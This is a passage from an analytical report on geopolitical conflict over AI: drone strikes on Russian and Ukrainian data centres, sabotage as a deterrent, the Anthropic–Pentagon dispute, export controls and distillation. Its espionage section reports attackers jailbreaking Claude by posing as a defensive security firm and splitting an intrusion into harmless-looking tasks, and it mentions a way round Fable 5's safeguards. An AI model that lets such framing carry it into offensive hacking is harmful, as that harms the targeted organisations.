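Ukraine hit back in October, starting with Yandex, Russia's leading search and AI company. Habertürk's *Yandex, veri merkezlerine saldırıların ardından finansal tahminlerini geri çekti* dates the drone strikes on its data centres to 8 October (Sasovo), 9 October (Kaluga) and 11 October (Vladimir). They shut down Sasovo, Vladimir and part of Kaluga. It was at first unclear what the Sasovo strike was aimed at, because the data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defence industry, as the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center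 reportedly hit in drone attack* noted. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes him as saying that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" and that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres.

On 14 October drones struck a data centre that Sberbank, a state-owned bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, was building at Balakovo. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) values the project at about $360 million, and Capital's *Dronele ucrainene au vizat infrastructura AI a Rusiei* says it was to house Russia's largest supercomputer. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reported that the bank confirmed the attack but said its services were running normally. This is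 unsurprising, because the data centre was not due to open until 2027. Of all the wartime strikes, this one most resembles an attack on a rival's future AI, although the only motive Ukraine's president had given for the campaign was retaliation.

Four days later Ukraine hit a data centre near St Petersburg belonging to VK, which runs Russia's main social network. The company that made the drones claimed serious damage, while the regional governor, in a statement carried by the state broadcaster Vesti, mentioned damage only to transformers and a warehouse. VK said its services were available as usual, but Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) cites a monitoring group that saw VK's network connectivity fall to 56% of normal. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, October's attacks hit six of the 12 large data centres that Yandex, VK and Sberbank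 own.

Yandex had restored the main functions of its services by the end of the month, but it could no longer predict its results for the year. It dropped its forecast of about 20% revenue growth, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). In November the company said it had recovered 97.16% of its customers' cloud data. The remaining 2.84% was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

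The damage to Yandex's AI work looks smaller than observers first feared. Ukraine hit the data centres housing all three of the company's supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Martin expected the strikes to set Russian AI back, because the machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. But Yandex has since said that all three survived and that it has moved them elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company has a reason to play down its losses, and the supercomputers could not be used while they were being moved.

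The exchange has continued. On the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. Russia's Defence Ministry said the centre was helping Ukrainian forces process intelligence and satellite images. Nobody has disclosed how badly it was damaged.

### From cloud companies to a frontier project

The attackers found these sites easy to reach and cheap to damage. The FP-1, the Ukrainian drone that hit VK, reportedly costs about $55,000. A hundred would cost $5.5 million, about 1.5% of the value of the Balakovo project. Many drones never arrive. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,015 on the night of the VK attack. At the same price, those would have cost Ukraine about $56 million, but the raid also set fire to oil depots and a warehouse.

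An attack by China or the United States on the other's AI would be different. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so adding data centres to their targets carried little extra political risk. Most of Iran's and Ukraine's targets were also within a few hundred kilometres of places where they could launch cheap drones. Texas is an ocean away from China, so China would need long-range missiles, agents inside the United States or a cyberattack.

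Frontier sites are also bigger than the Kaluga site, which is 63 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts. A larger site can lose several halls and keep working, but more of a country's compute depends on it.

Most importantly, nobody in these wars was trying to keep a rival from superintelligence. Russia is too far behind for that to be a motive. Sberbank puts the gap with the leaders at six to nine months, and Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts it at three to five years. The strikes succeeded as harassment and economic warfare. Stopping an AI project is harder, because it works only if the owner does not recover.

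### Damage is easier than denial

Hendrycks and his co-authors base MAIM on the claim that attacking an AI project costs much less than defending it. Wildeford and Delaney think mutual sabotage would still probably fail, because the developer could spread its work over many sites, keep backups and rebuild quickly, and anyone who had stolen a copy of the weights could use it to continue the work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a project can be cheap to damage but very hard to stop.

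Backups help the defender even more in AI than in ordinary cloud computing, where MiroHost lost a whole building but kept 95% of its customers running. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single large drive, and a developer can keep copies in a dozen places. An air strike on a frontier laboratory's data centre would therefore leave its existing models intact, but it would destroy chips that the laboratory needs to train the next model and to run the current one at scale.

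The length of the delay depends on how the laboratory uses its remaining chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100 units of compute, uses 60 for research and 40 to serve customers, and needs 12 more months of research to reach superintelligence. An attack destroys half of its chips, and replacing them takes six months, the upper estimate for rebuilding Yandex's sites. If the laboratory halves the compute for both uses, research runs at half speed for six months and finishes three months late. If it stops serving customers and gives research all 50 remaining units, research finishes one month late.

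Under the second plan, the project would be only 2.4 months late even if no chips were replaced. To delay it by seven months, roughly the American lead over China, the attacker would have to destroy about 62 of the 100 units and prevent any rebuilding. The example assumes that the surviving chips are as good as the others and can work together, which may be too optimistic for a laboratory that keeps its newest equipment on one campus. But it suggests that a government whose data centres were bombed would give up its chatbots long before it gave up trying to build superintelligence.

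Governments can force that choice on companies. After the October strikes, President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information services and to hand it over within 24 hours of an official instruction. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* describes the decree and the capacity shortage that led to it. Industry sources estimated that customers already occupied nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources, and some companies have begun looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

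That shortage is the best evidence for MAIM in this dispute. A country recovers quickly when it has spare buildings, spare power and a supplier willing to sell it chips. Russia is short of all three, and Western sanctions make every replacement slower and more expensive. China would be in a similar position if it lost advanced chips, because its own factories produce so few. The United States could reorder from Nvidia, though it would compete with every other customer for what TSMC can make.

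An attacker can also strike repeatedly. Drones hit three Yandex sites in four days, and the six-month estimate for rebuilding assumed no further attacks. A long campaign could keep a project disabled for longer than a single raid could. But each new strike exposes the attacker to retaliation again, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival for years amounts to war.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker has a use for the time. It might need six months to finish its own system, or to bring its rival to a negotiation. A government with no such plan may face the same project a year later, better defended and with a much more hostile owner.

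### Burying, hardening and spreading out

Martin told *Scientific American* that industry standards for data centre security concentrate on restricting physical access, which does nothing against a drone. Operators could put screens around exposed equipment, hang nets overhead, or install radar and cameras to detect drones. Stopping an approaching drone is harder, because aviation law usually forbids a company to jam it or shoot it down without official permission, and some newer drones do not use a radio link that could be jammed.

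Governments can go further. The Emirates are considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive systems inside mountains. Ukraine's digital minister has said the country is moving digital infrastructure underground. Rock stops most weapons, but the chips still need electricity from outside and a way to shed heat, so losing either can shut down a buried site even if the chips are undamaged.

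Protecting a site could cost far more than attacking it. If protection added just 10% to the price of Stargate UAE's first phase, it would cost $3 billion, enough to buy more than 50,000 drones at the FP-1's reported price. But protection only has to make cheap and deniable attacks fail, not stop every weapon an enemy could buy. The enemy must then either give up or use heavy missiles and be seen to start a war, and for two nuclear powers that may be enough protection.

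A project can also spread its work over many sites, and technical trends are making this easier. Pre-training works best when the chips are close together, because they constantly exchange results, though Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Post-training requires much less communication, since separate groups of chips can run tasks and send back only the results. Post-training probably now uses much of the leading laboratories' compute, so a good part of a frontier project can already run in scattered buildings.

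Spreading an AI project across several buildings does not help if they all depend on one electricity grid. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa calls the grid the strategic choke point in the AI race and warns that Chinese cyber operatives have already broken into America's grid. Federal cybersecurity rules cover only 10–20% of the system. Krejsa wants AI companies, which are paying for much of the grid's expansion, to demand better security from their suppliers. Batteries and on-site power stations would let a data centre keep running when the grid fails, although China makes most of the batteries.

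### A model of wearing down a rival

An attacker can reduce a country's AI capability by means other than bombing buildings. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises a model of these by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. The model treats a country's AI as the product of five resources: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people. Two rival countries each try to increase their own supply while reducing the other's.

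The model measures AI capability in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations per second, or a million petaFLOPS. The model assumes that a standard cabinet of 32 AI processors delivers 128 petaFLOPS, or 4 petaFLOPS per processor. Amazon's Indiana campus, which has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, would then have a theoretical capacity of about 1.9 zettaFLOPS. Deducting 10% for real conditions leaves about 1.7. An attacker can reduce this capacity directly, by force, or indirectly, through cyber operations, economic pressure, diplomacy or propaganda. For example, it could amplify local opposition to new data centres and power lines.

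The indirect methods leave less evidence of who was responsible, and some leave no proof that anyone was. A town that votes against a data centre may have been influenced by foreign propaganda or may just dislike the noise. Such methods would fit the lower end of MAIM's escalation ladder. They are also slow, so they are more useful to a government that wants to hold back a rival over a decade than to one that expects superintelligence within months.

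The model cannot yet show which method would work best. It maps how the resources affect each other but does not simulate them numerically, and the researchers describe its forecasts as notional. Some of its values are assumptions, including that a country needs five frontier models to reach each new generation of capability. It also does not yet cover sabotage of training data or of the chip supply chain.

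A laboratory that saved its newest chips from a burning building might have nowhere to run them. According to the summary, any rack of chips that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot house such racks without rebuilding. Yandex could move its supercomputers partly because their chips date from 2020.

### Retaliation

The missiles or drones would be the smallest of the attacker's losses. The victim could strike the attacker's own data centres, and the war in Ukraine suggests that it probably would. Neither side's retaliation there has deterred the other. Russia opened the campaign in September, lost the use of several of its largest sites in October, and was still attacking Ukrainian ones in December.

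According to LB.ua, Zelensky has argued that Russia suffered more because its digital economy is more centralised. By that logic the United States has a lot to lose, since it has far more AI compute than China. If an exchange of strikes destroyed half of each country's compute, the ratio between them would stay the same. A government that attacked to catch up would have gained nothing, but one that feared superintelligence, whoever built it, might consider the result a success. China would also need longer to replace its chips, unless the war interrupted production in Taiwan.

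TSMC, the main maker of AI chips, has most of its factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has spent decades preparing to take. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to win the AI race, they could reach those factories far more easily than a data centre in Texas. Destroying them would halt most of the growth in American compute for years, though existing data centres would keep running. China would lose less, because export controls already deny it many of the best chips. But Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output.

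Nuclear escalation is the gravest risk and the hardest to estimate. The Ukrainian strikes are mildly reassuring, since a country without nuclear weapons repeatedly hit a nuclear power's data centres and Russia answered with conventional weapons. But Russia had no reason to think that losing Yandex's servers would leave it defenceless, whereas an American attack on Chinese AI might look like the start of a larger campaign. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that a conventional campaign against targets on the Chinese mainland could lead Beijing to fear for its nuclear forces and consider using them while it still could. Placing a data centre next to an air base, as with Stargate UAE, would make such a misreading more likely, which is one reason *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends remote sites.

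Even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of a strike. If a government values a year's delay at 100 and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000 (invented numbers again), a 1% chance that the strike leads to nuclear war cancels the whole benefit. A government that expects to lose everything once its rival succeeds will value the delay much more, so Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether the same strike is prudent or insane.

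Attacks on data centres would harm civilians even without escalation. The attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). On the night of the VK strike, damage to the power network left about 20,000 people without electricity, as Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* reported, and attacks across the country killed at least one person. These casualties are low for a war because few people work in a data centre. The loss of services would harm more people. Frontier models now serve more than a billion people, including doctors and engineers, and a government that diverted its surviving chips to research would cut those users off first.

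### The law on striking early

To bomb a data centre lawfully in peacetime, an attacker would have to show that it was acting in self-defence. States and lawyers who accept that a country may act before it is attacked usually start from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

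A half-built superintelligence would not meet that test. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Stokes proposes that Washington examine strikes on Chinese data centres before China has AGI, and such strikes would face the same objection.

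Some governments have tried to loosen the test. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, which give little warning. Britain has endorsed a list of factors, written with terrorist attacks in mind, that includes how likely and how destructive an attack would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it. A state that believed it would soon be unable to stop a rival's AI could cite that last factor, and its belief might be correct.

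A state that claimed self-defence for attacking a rival's AI project would need to show that an attack was coming. In Fearon's model, a state can rationally go to war because it fears the terms a stronger rival will dictate, but no reading of self-defence allows an attack for that reason. If a rival lost control of its AI, the danger would be physical, but lawyers have not settled whether a threat that nobody intends can count as an armed attack.

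Once two countries are at war, the law allows an attacker to hit a data centre that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with that advantage. This is why Russia says of each Ukrainian site it hits that the army was using it. Most large data centres serve military and civilian users from the same racks, so the claim is often plausible and hard to check. Weighing military advantage against civilian harm is much harder for a laboratory whose military value lies in a system it has not yet built.

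## How governments have used, commandeered and withheld frontier AI

Governments have used frontier models in war and espionage, pressured the companies that build them, and tried to keep chips and models from other countries, though nobody has yet bombed a frontier AI project. Officials nearly always cite national security, which can mean wanting to dominate rivals, deny them a particular capability, protect their own industry, or avoid losing control of AI.

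### Choosing targets in Iran

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google helped at first but let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, now supplies the main Maven system. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, suggests targets and helps officers match them with weapons. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

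In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). If 20 officers had each spent 12 hours checking those targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That may be long enough to confirm that a missile launcher is in a field, but not to check whether an old record of a building is still correct.

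One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be right, because software can work as intended and still pass on an old mistake, and officers who approve hundreds of targets a day are less likely to notice it.

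Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after talks with the company had collapsed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. Amodei may have had no way of knowing, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its models, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The United States also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și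 compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military confirmed using the tools against Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. The military wanted to find and hit targets faster, an ordinary motive that doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. But Iran said it attacked Amazon's Bahrain site because the US military used it, so a government that fights with a commercial model can expose the companies hosting the model to attack.

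### Espionage and hacking

The best public evidence of state hacking with frontier models comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each attack. The group broke into a few of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

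The same month, Google reported that Russian military hackers had deployed malware in Ukraine that used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands to run on the victim's computer. The malware reached Qwen through another company's website, so Alibaba could not have stopped it by banning an account. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked for help with a report which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

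These reports are lopsided because American developers look for misuse and do not count their own government's operations as misuse. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms for using Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's order. An American cyber intrusion that relied on Claude would therefore not appear in Anthropic's threat reports.

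US officials talk more openly about using AI for defence. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used it to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. Vetted government security teams can now use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud for US government work. People still have to check each flaw and approve the repair, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 have been fixed. Attackers who obtained a list of the flaws could exploit any that remain. News reports cited in the California case named the NSA, which does both spying and cyber defence, among the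 agencies using Mythos.

Intelligence services did similar hacking before they had AI. According to the developers, none of the three campaigns aimed to stop a rival's AI project.

### What a government can do to a company at home

A government that wants a private company's model can buy access, but it then has to accept the company's terms or negotiate better ones. If the company refuses, the US government has several legal ways to pressure it.

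The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers. The act would be most useful if the Pentagon wanted more of something a developer already sold, such as computing time. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a developer to supply something it does not sell, such as a version of Claude retrained to refuse less. The government can also exclude a supplier as a security risk, which takes away the company's revenue and perhaps its partners but does not give the government the model.

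If the US government nationalised an AI company, it would gain the model, the chips and the buildings. President Truman tried something similar in 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Even if Congress agreed, the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took, which for Anthropic alone could mean more than a trillion dollars. Researchers could also resign rather than work for the state, and the government would need them more than the buildings to develop the next model. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme that would have avoided these problems by paying companies instead of taking them over.

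### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic to support classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a person making the decision.

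In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to deal with. His first argument is close to a fear of losing control of AI, while the Pentagon worried about being controlled by a company.

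Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Judge Lin pointed out in her order that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

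Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The bombing of Iran began the next day.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the official justification in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had become hostile. But Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government later backed away from the claim about access. On 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very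 close".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better argument for the Pentagon, one that does not depend on sabotage. Thayer objects that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. A commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work as instructed. But the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without punishing Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

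Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August Lin struck down the exclusion under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no sign that the company would do so. She also held that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. That law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that manipulation does not require bad intentions, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble,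 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also disagreed with Lin about retaliation, finding that the failed contract, not Anthropic's public statements, led to the exclusion.

The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. National Law Review notes that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a supply chain risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could exclude any contractor whose lawful conditions it disliked. The majority's reading gives the Pentagon considerable leverage over other AI developers, who can see what Anthropic's refusal led to.

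On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

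Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The department planned to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, limits much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

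But other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos. Freedom Bunker notes that Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. Officials who really expected sabotage would hardly have wanted the company's most powerful hacking model. A desire for dominance fits the government's conduct better, since it wanted the best AI without anyone else's conditions and was prepared to damage a leading American developer to make that point.

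### The order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not exclude foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts.

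Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

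Lutnick's reason fits a motive of denial, since he feared that particular rivals would gain a particular capability. But the licence requirement covered a hospital in Britain as well as a Chinese spy agency. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US power to restrict access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. They have a point, because a European company that had built its business on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight in a dispute that had nothing to do with Europe.

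On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models but kept the option of reimposing them. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for releasing these and future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

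The US government thus gained influence over future releases without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models, but the law firm Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties have much the same effect. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the June letters as the beginnings of government control over frontier releases.

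The order's legal basis is weak. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. A customer with staff in Canada has sued. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). If the courts accept this, one department could cut off worldwide access to a frontier model within hours.

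### How Beijing directs its companies

China has less need for public ultimatums because a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 also require makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with China's main civilian intelligence service. If a Chinese company used an AI model to find flaws in its own products, the state's hackers could learn about them before customers had installed a fix.

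Since 2023 companies have also had to register generative AI services offered to the Chinese public and submit them to security assessments, which cover political content. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips, though many of them preferred Nvidia's.

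A Chinese developer that objected could hardly expect a ruling like Lin's. But Beijing does not direct everything Chinese companies do. They compete hard with each other, and most still publish the weights of their best models. Officials say their rules balance security and development. The pressure to buy Chinese chips is consistent with a fear of being cut off, and American chip controls had given officials good reason for that fear.

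### Chip controls

In September 2022, shortly before the first broad controls on chip exports to China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued for dominance when he said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department gave a narrower reason when it published the rules, saying that China used such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

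US controls on chip exports no longer follow one clear principle. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. This covers a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia as well as one in Beijing. The Trump administration chose not to enforce a January 2025 rule that would have extended controls to much of the world. It also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and took a share of the proceeds, then tightened the controls again in November 2026. The H200 sales fit a commercial motive better than a desire for dominance.

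Chinese developers have confirmed that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese chips have since improved. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 now handles substantial live traffic for one of its models. Handling that traffic means answering customers' questions, which is usually easier than training a frontier model.

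American export controls on chips seem to limit China's compute much more than its models, which are only months behind despite the huge American advantage in chips. Nobody can observe how well China would have done with unlimited chips, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The controls have also given Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won. If Huawei catches up with Nvidia, the United States will have delayed China by some years but lost a lasting source of leverage.

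### Distillation and theft

Chinese companies can make up for some of the missing compute by training on the answers of American models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he complained that foreign companies could release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out the safeguards. The first complaint is mainly commercial. The White House promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate defences, according to Security Management. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would worry China's laboratories much.

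On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Even if the government knew, it may not have ordered the extraction, and the companies had strong commercial reasons of their own.

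Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. American agencies also accept that it is legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The Chinese defence is weaker on how Chinese companies got access to American models. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

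People disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. ChinaTalk estimates that distillation roughly halves what would otherwise be a 13-month American lead. On that estimate, if all the American companies could reduce what distillers obtain by 90%, and the benefit to China fell in proportion, the lead would grow from about six and a half months to just over 12, the lower end of the lead Anthropic wants by 2028. American officials therefore have a reason to fight distillation whether they want dominance or only to protect an industry.

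In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied Google's confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. They would have helped a competitor build the machines to train its own models, though they did not contain any model's weights.

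Prosecutors said that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government as well as himself. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. He seems mainly to have wanted to make money from his own company, and China's policy of rewarding people who bring home foreign technology made that more attractive. Such a policy can let a government benefit from theft without sending a spy.

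### China's draft export controls

China now has AI technology of its own that it wants to keep. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

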